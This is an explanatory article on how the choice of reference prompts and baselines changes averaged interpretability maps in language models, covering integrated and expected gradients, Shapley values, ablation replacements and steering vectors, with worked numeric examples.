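# How the choice of reference prompts shapes averaged attribution and steering maps

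## What these methods average, and over which inputs

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs, and sometimes to change those outputs by changing the network's internal state. In many of their methods, they run the network on a collection of reference inputs, compute some quantity for each, and use the mean on inputs from outside the collection. For a language model, the reference inputs are prompts, and the mean, or averaged map, is a vector or a matrix. The map should depend on the model, but it also depends on the collection. The same formula on the same model can give one map for encyclopedia articles and another for chat transcripts.

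### Tokens, hidden states and slopes

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that process every position in the sequence. The numbers these layers compute are the model's activations. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer in terms of its residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each token position. This vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers the model looks up for that token. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back in, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

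After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. At the layers in between, the residual stream vector is also called the hidden state, or h. A researcher can pause the computation at one of these layers, change h, and let the remaining layers run.

Gradients describe what a small alteration of this kind would do. When the output of interest is a single number, such as the logit of one token, the gradient lists the slope of that number with respect to each entry of h. When the output is itself a vector, the slopes fill a matrix called the Jacobian, whose entry in row i and column j gives the change in output i per unit of change in input j. If f stands for everything the model does after a given layer, and δ for a small change to h, then

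f(h + δ) ≈ f(h) + J(h)δ.

The Jacobian J(h) is evaluated at a single point h. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) notes that the approximation becomes exact as δ shrinks to zero, and that its usable range is narrower where f curves strongly. In a language model, the local Jacobian relates the hidden state at one position of one prompt to the final-layer state at the same position or a later one, so a different prompt gives a different matrix.

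### Attribution, ablation and steering

Attribution divides a prediction among the parts of the input. In *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) treat it as dividing the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline, a second input that represents some reference state. Many methods require the scores to add up to that difference, a property called completeness. If a sentence gets a logit of 5 and the baseline a logit of 1, the scores of the words must sum to 4. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, this gives only one equation with as many unknowns as features, so infinitely many solutions exist and each method needs further rules to pick one.

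Ablation tests what a component of the model contributes. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an intervention in which the researcher overwrites the component's activation with a substitute value, runs the rest of the model, and measures how much the output changes. A large change suggests that the behaviour depends on the component.

Steering uses similar access to the activations to control the model rather than diagnose it. The researcher changes the hidden state h to h + αv, where v is a vector and α sets its strength, and expects the output to shift towards a trait such as honesty. This works to the extent that the model represents the trait as a direction in its activation space, an assumption that Zhang and colleagues list as the main limitation.

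### The common form

All these uses can involve an average of the form

M(D) = E[m(x)], where x is a random draw from D.

The reference distribution D is the population of inputs over which the method averages, and m(x) is the quantity it computes on a single input x. Researchers don't have access to all of D, so they draw a finite reference set x₁, …, xₙ and use the mean of m(x₁), …, m(xₙ) to estimate M(D), the average of m(x) over D.

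The reference inputs play different roles from one method to another.

| Method | What m(x) is | Role of the reference inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | The attribution of a fixed input, with x as its baseline | A baseline to subtract |
| Mean ablation | A component's activation on x | A value to substitute |
| Steering vector | The hidden state on x, averaged over two prompt sets | The mean of one set is the baseline for the other |
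| Jacobian lens | The local Jacobian on x | Contexts in which to measure slopes |

Subtraction is the most familiar of these roles. Integrated gradients, an attribution method that sums gradients along the straight line from a baseline to the input, needs one baseline, and expected gradients averages its result over many. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) proved that a family of attributions based on Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a payoff among players, also fits the common form, because the attribution against a distribution of references equals the average of the attributions against each reference. A steering vector also involves subtraction, since it is usually M(D₊) − M(D₋), the mean hidden state on prompts that elicit a behaviour minus the mean on prompts that elicit its opposite.

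Ablation replaces a component's activation with a reference value. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists the usual options: zero, the component's mean activation over a dataset, or its activation on another input. Only zero requires no reference inputs, though it is still a choice of reference value.

The Jacobian lens reads hidden states as words using a Jacobian averaged over reference prompts. These prompts are only the points at which the method measures the model's slopes; it does not subtract them or substitute them for anything. This makes the choice of prompts easier to overlook, because no baseline appears in the formula that the user later applies.

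Not every method with a reference distribution fits this form. The original formulation of SHAP, an attribution method, treats some features as absent and replaces them with values that are likely given the features still present. The distribution it draws from therefore depends on which features are present, and Merrick and Taly show that no single reference distribution reproduces the result.

### What happens when the mixture changes

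An average is linear in the distribution behind it. Suppose a researcher mixes a share ε of prompts from a new distribution N into an old distribution D. A random draw from the mixture comes from D with probability 1 − ε and from N with probability ε, so

M(mixture) = (1 − ε)M(D) + εM(N) = M(D) + ε[M(N) − M(D)].

With ε = 0.05, the map moves 5% of the way from its old value to the new prompts' average. To move it halfway, half of the averaged inputs must come from N. A 5% move can still change an entry considerably if the two averages are far apart. For example, an entry that averages 1 on the old prompts and 41 on the new ones becomes 3 in the mixture. If the two averages are equal, the entry doesn't change, however many new prompts are added.

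The new prompts affect the average according to their share of its terms, which need not equal their share of the prompts. If the method weights every token position equally and the new prompts are twice as long as the old ones, they supply about 9.5% of the terms when they make up 5% of the prompts.

The linearity also applies only to the map itself. In mean ablation, the replacement value changes in proportion to ε, but the model's output need not, because the later layers are nonlinear. The same is true of anything computed from an averaged matrix by a nonlinear step, such as its singular values (the factors by which the matrix stretches its principal directions) or a lens's ranking of words. A small ε can swap two words with nearly equal scores and leave the rest of the ranking unchanged.

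### Too few reference prompts, or the wrong ones

A one-dimensional example shows how the choice of reference distribution can change an averaged map. Let the model be f(h) = h², where the hidden state h is a single number. Its slope at h is 2h, so its average slope is twice the mean of the reference distribution. If that distribution is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, the average slope is +2. If the mean is −1 instead, the average slope is −2. The function is the same in both cases, but the first average implies that raising h raises the output, and the second implies that it lowers it.

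The average over a finite sample from the first distribution will not be exactly +2. The gap between the average over the reference set and the average over its whole distribution is sampling error, and it shrinks with more draws. The slopes have a standard deviation of 2, so the standard error of their mean is 2/√n, or 0.2 for a hundred draws and 0.02 for ten thousand.

Now suppose the researcher wants the slope at h = −2, which is −4. The estimate of +2 is off by 6, and ten thousand draws only make the estimate of +2 more precise. This gap between the average over the reference distribution D and the value for the inputs of interest is reference mismatch. A small standard error does not rule it out, because the standard error measures how well the sample represents D, not whether D is the right population.

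Having a few relevant inputs in the reference set does not fix the mismatch either. A normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1 produces values of −2 or lower about once in 740 draws, so they barely affect the average. The average is linear in the mixture weights, so mixing in 5% from the distribution with mean −1 moves the average slope only from +2 to +1.8, which still has the wrong sign.

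Switching entirely to the distribution with mean −1 gives an average of −2, which has the right sign but is half the slope of −4 at h = −2. This reduces the mismatch from 6 to 2. The remaining mismatch comes from describing a varying slope by one number, and it would vanish only if the slope were constant over the inputs of interest. The choice of reference inputs matters to the extent that m(x) varies from one input to the next. For f(h) = 3h, any reference distribution gives 3.

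Averaging can also hide this variation. With a reference mean of 0, positive and negative slopes cancel and the average is zero, although the output responds to h almost everywhere. Merrick and Taly warn of the same cancellation in attributions, where a feature with large effects of opposite sign against different baselines gets a small mean score and looks unimportant. Matrices can cancel too. Rotating a vector a quarter turn left or right preserves its length, but the average of the two rotation matrices sends every vector to zero. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that an average Jacobian "has no reason to behave like any of its elements".

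The value +2 is still correct for the inputs it was averaged over. Yan and colleagues rely on Stein's lemma, which implies that the average slope over normally distributed inputs equals the slope of the least-squares line over those inputs. In the example, the map is the line 2h, which has a mean squared error of 2 on the distribution with mean 1. The same map fits the distribution with mean −1 very poorly, with an error of 34, compared with 2 for the line −2h.

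The average slope matches the slope of the best-fitting line because the inputs are normally distributed. If they instead follow an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail, with the same mean and variance (both 1), the average slope of h² is still +2, but the best-fitting line has slope 4. An averaged slope therefore need not be the best linear predictor, even on its own reference distribution. Yan and colleagues derive a formula for this gap. Ostrow and colleagues object to treating the averaged Jacobian as an approximate least-squares map because the hidden states of transformers are far from normal, with a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

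### Compared with what?

Reference mismatch is always relative to some inputs of interest, so we can't call a reference distribution right or wrong without saying what the map is for. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the choices hidden in attribution methods and the question each one answers. For the reference, that question is "Compared to what?" They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Merrick and Taly give the example of software that grades a student's work B+. To learn why the work missed an A−, one should compare it with submissions that got an A−. Comparing it with all submissions answers a different question, and different features may matter.

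The same holds when the reference supplies a replacement value. For example, a model should complete "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave some milk to" with "Mary". A researcher who takes the replacement activations from a sentence that differs only in its names will find the components that track names. If the activations come from an unrelated sentence, the researcher will also find components that respond to shops, milk or sentence structure. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) therefore recommends narrow variations for exploring what each component does, and a wide range of prompts for confirming an account of the whole mechanism.

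An averaged slope depends on which contexts are included in the average. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens, argues that a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to voice a concept with the way that prompt uses the concept. Averaging over many prompts is meant to isolate the general disposition. A researcher studying that disposition wants the average even where it differs from the local value, but the difference is an error for someone predicting how an intervention will affect a particular prompt, who needs the local value.

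Some methods don't let the user choose the reference. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) distinguish three families: sensitivity methods, which measure a local slope and have no baseline; attribution methods whose baseline is implicit in the formula; and attribution methods whose baseline the user selects. They treat these families as answers to different questions rather than rival estimates of one true explanation. There need not be one correct reference, then, but a given question can still rule out most candidates, and readers can't tell which question a map answers if it is published without its reference distribution.

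## Choosing the baseline for gradient attributions

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method that works on a trained network without modifying it. The user has to choose the reference, or baseline, and for a small enough function we can work out by hand how much that choice matters. Much of the later work on the method concerns what the baseline should be.

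### The formula and how to compute it

For a model output f, an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x, x′) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope of the output with respect to feature i along that line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input.

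The slope at the input alone would often mislead. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of Inception V4, an image classifier, along the line from a baseline to an image. The score for the correct class rises quickly near the baseline and then flattens, so the slopes at the image can be small even for pixels that the network relies on.

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness: the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′). By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at a rate equal to the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the slope for each feature, and integrating that rate gives the total change. The argument works for any baseline, so completeness can't help anyone choose between baselines. It does provide a check on the arithmetic. The computation runs as follows:

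1. Pick the number to explain, such as the logit of one token, and a baseline.
2. Place S evenly spaced points on the line from the baseline to the input.
3. Compute the gradient of the output at each point.
4. Average the gradients and multiply each entry by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
5. Compare the sum of the attributions with f(x) − f(x′), and increase S if the gap is large.

In a language model, every entry of a token's embedding gets a score. Summing a token's entry scores gives one score per token and preserves completeness. *DBR* (2025), which uses integrated gradients to find words that a classifier relies on as shortcuts, instead takes the length of each token's vector of scores. This discards the signs, and the token scores no longer sum to the difference in output.

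### A product of two features

For f = x₁x₂, the input (2, 3) gives an output of 6. The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the slope with respect to x₂ is x₁. Along the straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input, x₂ rises from 0 to 3, so the average slope for x₁ is 1.5. Multiplying this by the change in x₁, which is 2, gives x₁ an attribution of 3. For x₂, the average slope is 1 and the change is 3, so its attribution is also 3.

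A computer would approximate this using a finite number of points. With four points, at α = ¼, ½, ¾ and 1, each feature gets 3.75, so the sum is 7.5 instead of the required 6. With a hundred points, the sum is 6.06. This numerical error is separate from sampling error and reference mismatch, and step 5 reveals it.

Other baselines give different attributions, and no number of points makes them agree.

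| Baseline | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 6 | 0 |
| Half (2, 0), half (0, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| 90% (2, 0), 10% (0, 3) | 0.6 | 5.4 |

The output is 0 at all three baselines, so every row sums to 6. Each row correctly attributes the change in output between its own baseline and the input. Only x₂ changes from the baseline (2, 0), rising from 0 to 3, while only x₁ changes from (0, 3), rising from 0 to 2.

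The last two rows use the same two baselines and differ only in their proportions, but one gives an even split and the other a ninefold difference. The proportions in a set of reference inputs therefore affect the result even if the researcher didn't choose them deliberately.

Averaging the attributions also gives a different result from averaging the baselines. The midpoint of (2, 0) and (0, 3) is (1, 1.5), where the output is 1.5. With that midpoint as the baseline, integrated gradients gives each feature 2.25, rather than the 3 each gets from averaging the attributions, because f is nonlinear.

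### Features that match the baseline

The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ multiplies the whole integral, so a feature that equals its baseline value gets a score of zero, however strongly the model depends on it. With the baseline (2, 0), the average slope for x₁ is 1.5, yet its attribution is 0.

The usual baseline for images is a black image. Black pixels then score zero even where they make up the object, as in a photograph of a killer whale. Any other constant colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives a medical example. Suppose a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's record shows a level of 0. With a baseline of zeros, blood sugar gets zero attribution for the prediction of high risk, although a level of 0 would be fatal.

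A score of zero is right for a feature that is really missing. The trouble starts when the value that stands for "missing" also occurs as a real value. The same article compares several ways around this for images, and each has a cost:

- The valid image farthest from the input differs from it at every pixel, but contains a lot of information about the input and so doesn't represent missing information.
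- A blurred copy removes detail, but pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change and get low scores.
- Random noise favours no colour, but some noise pixels will match the input by chance.

A zero attribution can also arise inside a transformer. *LIG* (2026) traces attributions within a transformer layer, and one of its options uses a token's own input vector as the reference. This makes the token's contribution to itself zero by construction. The method replaces that zero with the self-contribution from a zero baseline, rescaled to fit the contributions of the other tokens, so the resulting map combines two references.

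### Baselines for text

No point in embedding space means "no word here" unless training gave it that meaning. The common choices differ in how close they come.

The zero embedding is the simplest baseline, and *DBR* uses it. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses integrated gradients to decide how to steer language models, lists it as an option alongside masking, so the choice of baseline can affect interventions as well as explanations. But a language model doesn't normally receive a vector of zeros in training. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) reports that replacing dropped tokens with zero vectors often caused infinite gradients during continued pretraining, and that using the average embedding instead removed the problem. That result concerns training rather than attribution, but integrated gradients also needs well-behaved gradients near its baseline. A likely cause is that many transformers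 rescale each vector to a standard size before passing it to a layer. Shrinking an embedding towards zero then changes the first layer's input very little until the vector is almost zero, where the gradients become very large. Integrated gradients can miss this region if it samples too few points between the baseline and the input.

One possible baseline is the padding token, which fills unused positions when texts of different lengths share a batch. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that autoregressive models, which predict text from left to right, never learn to treat padding or zero embeddings as an absence of information.

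**Mask token.** For models that learn to fill in hidden tokens, a special mask token does mean that the content is unknown. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses it as the baseline for a diffusion language model, which learns to predict masked tokens at every position. Training shows the model both endpoints of the line from mask to word but not the blends between them, so the paper overstates the case when it describes the line as a path of states from training. The mask is also less natural for RoBERTa, an older model whose training hid about 15% of the tokens at a time, because a fully masked sentence is unfamiliar to it.

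The average embedding over the vocabulary avoids the extreme point at zero, but it isn't the embedding of any word. As the example with the midpoint (1, 1.5) showed, comparing with an average baseline isn't the same as comparing with many words and averaging the results.

The baseline can be a contrasting prompt, such as "The capital of Italy is" when explaining why a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". If each country's name is one token, the prompts differ at one position. Integrated gradients then gives every shared token a score of zero and, by completeness, gives "France" the entire difference in the logit of "Paris" between the two prompts. Running the model on both prompts gives the same number without gradients, so integrated gradients adds information about the tokens only when the prompts differ in several places.

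*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes four of these fills for RoBERTa: zero, mask, padding and the average embedding. It leaves the sentence-boundary tokens unchanged, so they score zero, and prefers a baseline where the output is close to zero, because the scores then sum to the prediction. It warns that attributions are reliable only with an appropriate baseline. It also describes a variant that masks one word at a time and holds the rest of the sentence fixed. This keeps the baseline close to ordinary text but requires a separate integration for each word, and each score is again a difference between two runs.

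Researchers often use their software's default baseline. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), which compares attributions from models such as Llama-2 with brain recordings, used the Captum library's default for integrated gradients. For a related method, it set every token ID to 0. A token ID of 0 selects the first entry in the vocabulary rather than an embedding of zeros. In GPT-2's vocabulary that entry is an exclamation mark, so the baseline for a model with that vocabulary would be a row of exclamation marks.

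Most of the measured comparisons of baselines use image classifiers or synthetic data, and it's uncertain how far their rankings hold for language models.

### Averaging over a distribution of baselines

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, replaced the single baseline with a distribution D, normally the training data. They call the result expected gradients:

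EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ],

where x′ comes from D and α is uniform between 0 and 1. This equals the average of integrated gradients over all baselines in D. A full integration for every baseline would be expensive, so the algorithm samples both quantities together:

1. Draw a baseline x′ from the reference set and a random α.
2. Compute the gradient at the point x′ + α(x − x′) and multiply each entry by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
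3. Repeat with new draws and average the results.

Each draw requires one gradient computation. The numerical error of the grid becomes part of the sampling error, which shrinks with more draws. The attributions sum to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines.

In the product example with the 90/10 mixture, every draw gives either (0, 6) or (6, 0). After a hundred draws, the estimate for x₁ has an expected value of 0.6 and a standard error of 0.18. If we wanted equal shares, the right answer for x₁ would be 3, and the gap between 0.6 and 3 would be reference mismatch.

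Erion and colleagues demonstrated the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by computing integrated gradients and expected gradients for a pretrained Inception V4 network. They used a black baseline and 200 points for integrated gradients, and 200 samples for expected gradients. The maps from integrated gradients left black pixels unmarked. Expected gradients doesn't force any particular pixel value to score zero, because the reference photographs have different colours at each position. The demonstration is a few example maps, so it illustrates the algebra but doesn't measure how often the problem matters.

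Erion and colleagues compared attribution methods on synthetic data with 60 features, some in groups of three with a correlation of 0.99. They scored each method on 18 metrics by removing or keeping features in order of attribution and tracking the model's output. Expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of the metrics, usually by a few percent. On the first metric, for example, expected gradients scored 3.731, integrated gradients 3.667 and plain gradients 0.096. A binomial test gave p = 0.00007, but it treats the metrics as independent trials when they all score the same attributions on the same data. The advantage over integrated gradients looks consistent but small, and most of the improvement over plain gradients came from integrating along a path at all.

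Deng and colleagues argue in general terms that averaging makes one baseline less likely to dominate the result. The result still depends on the references, because a feature that takes the same value in the input and in every reference input scores zero. If all reference prompts open with the same system message as the prompt under study, the words of that message score zero even if they determine the model's answer. With text, the straight line between input and baseline also requires both to have the same number of tokens. Researchers therefore have to cut or pad the reference prompts, and the method then compares each token with whichever one is at the same position.

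### Shapley values and correlated features

Shapley values are another way to divide a prediction among features. Features are added one at a time, and each is credited with the average change it causes in the prediction over all possible orders. To apply this to a model, we must decide what the model outputs when only some features are present. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that researchers have made this decision in several ways and obtained very different attributions, even though the Shapley value is provably unique.

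In Baseline Shapley, features in the coalition S keep their values from the input and all others take their values from a baseline:

v(S) = f(x_S; x′_rest).

For the product x₁x₂, Baseline Shapley gives the same attributions as integrated gradients with any baseline. The two methods can differ on other functions because integrated gradients moves both features together, while Baseline Shapley switches them on one after the other. With f = (x₁ + x₂)³, the input (5, 1) and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46.

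Random Baseline Shapley averages v(S) over baselines drawn from a distribution D, whereas Baseline Shapley uses a single baseline. Expected gradients differs from integrated gradients in the same way, and the choice of D matters just as much in both averaged methods.

Correlated features complicate that choice. Sundararajan and Najmi consider two binary features that always agree, so that (0, 0) and (1, 1) each occur half the time. The model is again f = x₁x₂, and the input is (1, 1). If the researcher draws whole baselines from the data, the average baseline output is 0.5 and each feature gets an attribution of 0.25. If the researcher instead draws each feature separately from its marginal distribution, which records how often each value occurs on its own, the baselines also include (0, 1) and (1, 0). The average output then falls to 0.25 and each attribution rises to 0.375, because the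 attributions now partly reflect the model's behaviour on inputs that never occur in the data.

Whole baselines only partly avoid this problem. When Baseline Shapley takes x₁ = 1 from the input and x₂ = 0 from the baseline (0, 0), it runs the model on (1, 0). In text, the same step would keep "San" and replace "Francisco" with a word from an unrelated prompt.

The original SHAP convention accounts for the correlation by averaging the output only over data points that match the input on the features in S. However, it can credit a feature the model doesn't use. If the model in the example is f = x₁, the method gives both features 0.25, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. Random Baseline Shapley correctly gives 0.5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

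Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. The model ignored seven of its ten features, but the conditional method still gave those seven non-zero scores, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a protected attribute such as sex should therefore avoid the conditional method, even though Baseline Shapley may test the model on unlikely combinations of feature values.

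### Giving some baselines more weight

Expected gradients counts every baseline equally. Critics object that many baselines are uninformative for a given input and dilute the result. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) observes that the method often overstates the importance of irrelevant background in images. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, respond with weights that depend on the input:

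WGᵢ(x) = Σₖ wₖ IGᵢ(x, x⁽ᵏ⁾), with wₖ proportional to 1/Dₖ.

The algorithm ranks the pixels by their attributions against baseline k and masks them from the top until the class score has halved. Dₖ is the number of pixels it masks. If Dₖ is 100 for one baseline and 300 for another, the first gets a weight of 0.75 and the second 0.25.

Tran and colleagues tested this on seven pretrained image networks, using photographs from ImageNet and COCO and six baselines: black, white, the image's median colour, the mean colour of its corners, and two noise images. Weighting reduced the average area under the score curve as important pixels are removed from 0.0575 to 0.0428 (lower is better). It also raised the average overlap between important pixels and the labelled object from 0.4071 to 0.4554 (higher is better). The mean relative gains were 27.31% and 11.89%. Both measures improved on all seven networks,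 though the vision transformer, the network most similar to a language model, had the smallest gains. Computation took about 5.7 times as long, at 3.45 seconds per image instead of 0.60.

The first gain is less impressive than it looks because the weights favour baselines whose top pixels quickly lower the score, which is also what the deletion measure rewards. The overlap result is more independent of the weights, although a model can legitimately rely on background outside the labelled object. The equal-weight average also used six artificial images, whereas Erion and colleagues sample from real training data. The comparison therefore shows that equal weighting is a poor way to combine black, white and noise, but it doesn't show how much weighting would help with a well-chosen set of photographs.

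Weighting doesn't correct for uneven proportions of baselines either. In the product example, setting the top-ranked feature to zero makes the output zero, whichever baseline produced the ranking, so both baselines have D = 1. A set with nine copies of (2, 0) and one of (0, 3) therefore still gives an average attribution of (0.6, 5.4).

The weights change with each input, so the reference changes too. The attributions sum to f(x) minus a weighted average of the baseline outputs. Because this average can differ between inputs, their scores are harder to compare than scores computed against a fixed distribution.

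### Defining neutrality by the model's output

Another response is to stop asking which input looks neutral and ask which prediction is neutral. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, use the maximum-entropy prediction, which gives every class the same probability. The method starts at the input and moves towards that prediction:

1. Compute the model's class probabilities for the input.
2. Plot a path from these probabilities to the uniform distribution. The square roots of a set of probabilities form a vector of length 1, so the path can follow the shortest arc on a sphere.
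3. Divide the path into waypoints and change the input in small steps, so that its prediction approximately follows them. Smoothness terms discourage speckled changes to the image.
4. Integrate the gradient of the target logit along the route that the input actually took, and reverse the sign so that the scores run from the endpoint to the input.

The user no longer supplies a baseline image, but the procedure still ends at one, and the attributions sum to the difference between the logit at the input and the logit at that final image. Many images could produce a uniform prediction. The step sizes and smoothness settings influence which of them the path approaches, and the path may end before the prediction becomes uniform.

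Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten earlier methods, including expected gradients, on six ImageNet networks. On five of them, FRInGe had the highest mean on a score that measures how well the size of the attributions matches the change in confidence as pixels return to the image. On ResNet-18, it scored 0.597, against 0.443 for integrated gradients and 0.577 for BlurIG, which integrates along a path of increasingly blurred images. BlurIG did better on tests that use only the ranking of the attributions, scoring 0.563 against FRInGe's 0.492 when pixels were inserted. Those tests replace missing pixels with blurred ones, and Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that this favours a method that uses blur. An evaluation that removes features also needs a reference, and it can favour attributions that use the same one.

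A uniform distribution over ImageNet's thousand classes can plausibly represent an uninformed prediction. It fits next-token prediction less well because some tokens are far more common than others even without context, so a uniform prediction over the vocabulary would be strange rather than uninformed. The framework also allows other targets, such as a tie between two selected classes, which might translate better to a choice between two answers.

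For a two-class classifier, the maximum-entropy prediction is a probability of 0.5 for each class, so the neutral inputs are those on the decision boundary. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, recommend a baseline on this boundary, within the range of the data, and as close as possible to the input. If the baseline is distant, the path from baseline to input can cross the boundary more than once, which mixes slopes from different parts of the boundary.

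Morasso and colleagues' search algorithm starts from a sample, checks its predicted class, and steps towards a random example of the other class. The steps shrink as the probability approaches 0.5. Repeated searches produce many boundary points, and the user picks the closest. They tested the algorithm on four synthetic datasets, from two-feature clusters to simulated brain images with 53 informative features out of 5,290. On the two-feature data, the points matched the boundary found by an exact method. Baselines that met the guidelines gave only positive attributions, while poorly placed baselines gave both positive and negative ones.

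Morasso and colleagues treat the positive signs as a benefit, but a linear model shows their drawback. Let the score be 2x₁ + x₂, with the boundary at zero, so the input (3, −1) scores 5. The baseline (0, 0) is also on the boundary and gives attributions of 6 and −1, which show that the negative x₂ lowered the score. The closest boundary point, (1, −2), gives 4 and 1. Any other input to this model would also get an 80/20 split from its closest boundary point, because the direction to that point depends only on the weights. Attributions from the closest point therefore show which changes would most easily reverse the decision, but little about how this input's own values produced it.

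### Which baseline for which question

The person asking for an explanation may have a specific alternative in mind. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a rejected loan applicant, who can finish school but can't become younger. A baseline with the applicant's own age gives age a score of zero and divides the attribution among things the applicant could change. The zero score is useful here, although it causes trouble for black pixels. Similarly, *GANMEX*, a paper on explaining why a classifier chose one class over another, criticises the habit of treating the baseline as an afterthought and filling it with one uniform value.

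The question may also concern a concept rather than individual features. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) represent a concept as a direction in a network's activations and build baselines by removing some or all of the input's component along that direction. Choosing replacements for internal activations raises further problems, but the same principle applies, and Schrouff and colleagues expect the best baseline to differ between applications.

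| Question | Suitable baseline | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Why this answer and not the answer to a similar prompt? | The similar prompt | Shared tokens score zero |
| What sets this input apart from typical ones? | Many draws from the typical population | The proportions in the population affect the scores |
| What does each word add to having no information? | A mask token, if training gave it that meaning | Autoregressive models have no equivalent |
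| What could this person change? | An input with the same fixed attributes | Fixed attributes score zero even if they mattered |
| What would most easily reverse the decision? | The nearest point on the decision boundary | The signs no longer show what counted against it |
| How much does a concept contribute? | The same activation without the concept | The answer depends on how well the direction captures the concept |

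For current chatbots, the third question is the hardest to answer, because nearly all of them are autoregressive. A researcher can compute the attributions with several imperfect baselines, such as the average embedding and a sample of ordinary prompts, and see which words rank highly with all of them. It also helps to publish the model's output on each baseline, because if a supposedly empty prompt already gives the answer a high logit, the attributions explain only the small remainder.

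## Choosing what replaces an ablated activation

Ablation requires choosing a reference for an internal activation instead of for the model's input. The researcher replaces one component's activation with this reference and measures how much the output changes. The component can be a neuron, a direction in the residual stream, an attention head, or an MLP block. Within a transformer layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and MLP blocks process each position separately.

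Suppose a component has the value 5 on the prompt of interest, and the output is twice the component's value. Replacing 5 with r lowers the output by 2(5 − r).

| Replacement | Value | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10 |
| Mean over web text | 1 | 8 |
| Mean over prompts for the same task | 4 | 2 |

All three effects are correct. Of the 10 units the component contributes, 2 are present on average web text, another 6 come with the task, and the last 2 depend on the individual prompt. A researcher who replaces the activation with zero might call the component essential, and one who replaces it with the task mean might call it minor, because they have measured different parts of the same contribution.

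Ablation effects, like attributions, can cancel in an average when their signs differ, so researchers often average a loss that can't be negative. A common choice is the KL divergence, which measures how far the ablated model's output probabilities are from the original ones.

### What each replacement removes and keeps

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can damage the output: deletion, which removes the information the component carried about the prompt, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Suppose a classifier has only two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is removed, the sensible output is 50% for each class, with a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier becomes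 certain of the wrong class and the loss is infinite. The measured loss includes both effects, but only deletion shows how much the model needs the component.

| Replacement | Removes | Keeps | Does the value otherwise occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component outputs | Nothing | Often not |
| Mean over a reference set | Whatever varies across the set | Whatever is constant across the set | Not necessarily |
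| Activation from another prompt (resampling) | Information about the current prompt | Whatever is constant across the set, plus details of the other prompt | Yes, but rarely alongside the current prompt's other activations |
| Activation from a paired prompt (counterfactual) | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Whatever the two prompts share | Yes, and it usually fits the other activations better |
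| Loss-minimising constant (optimal ablation) | Information about the current prompt | The fixed value that disturbs the output least | Not necessarily |

Zero has no special meaning in most networks. Training with dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero, can give it one, much as training gives a mask token its meaning. But Li and Janson point out that dropout also makes the network more likely to spread the same computation over many components, which makes each component's role harder to identify.

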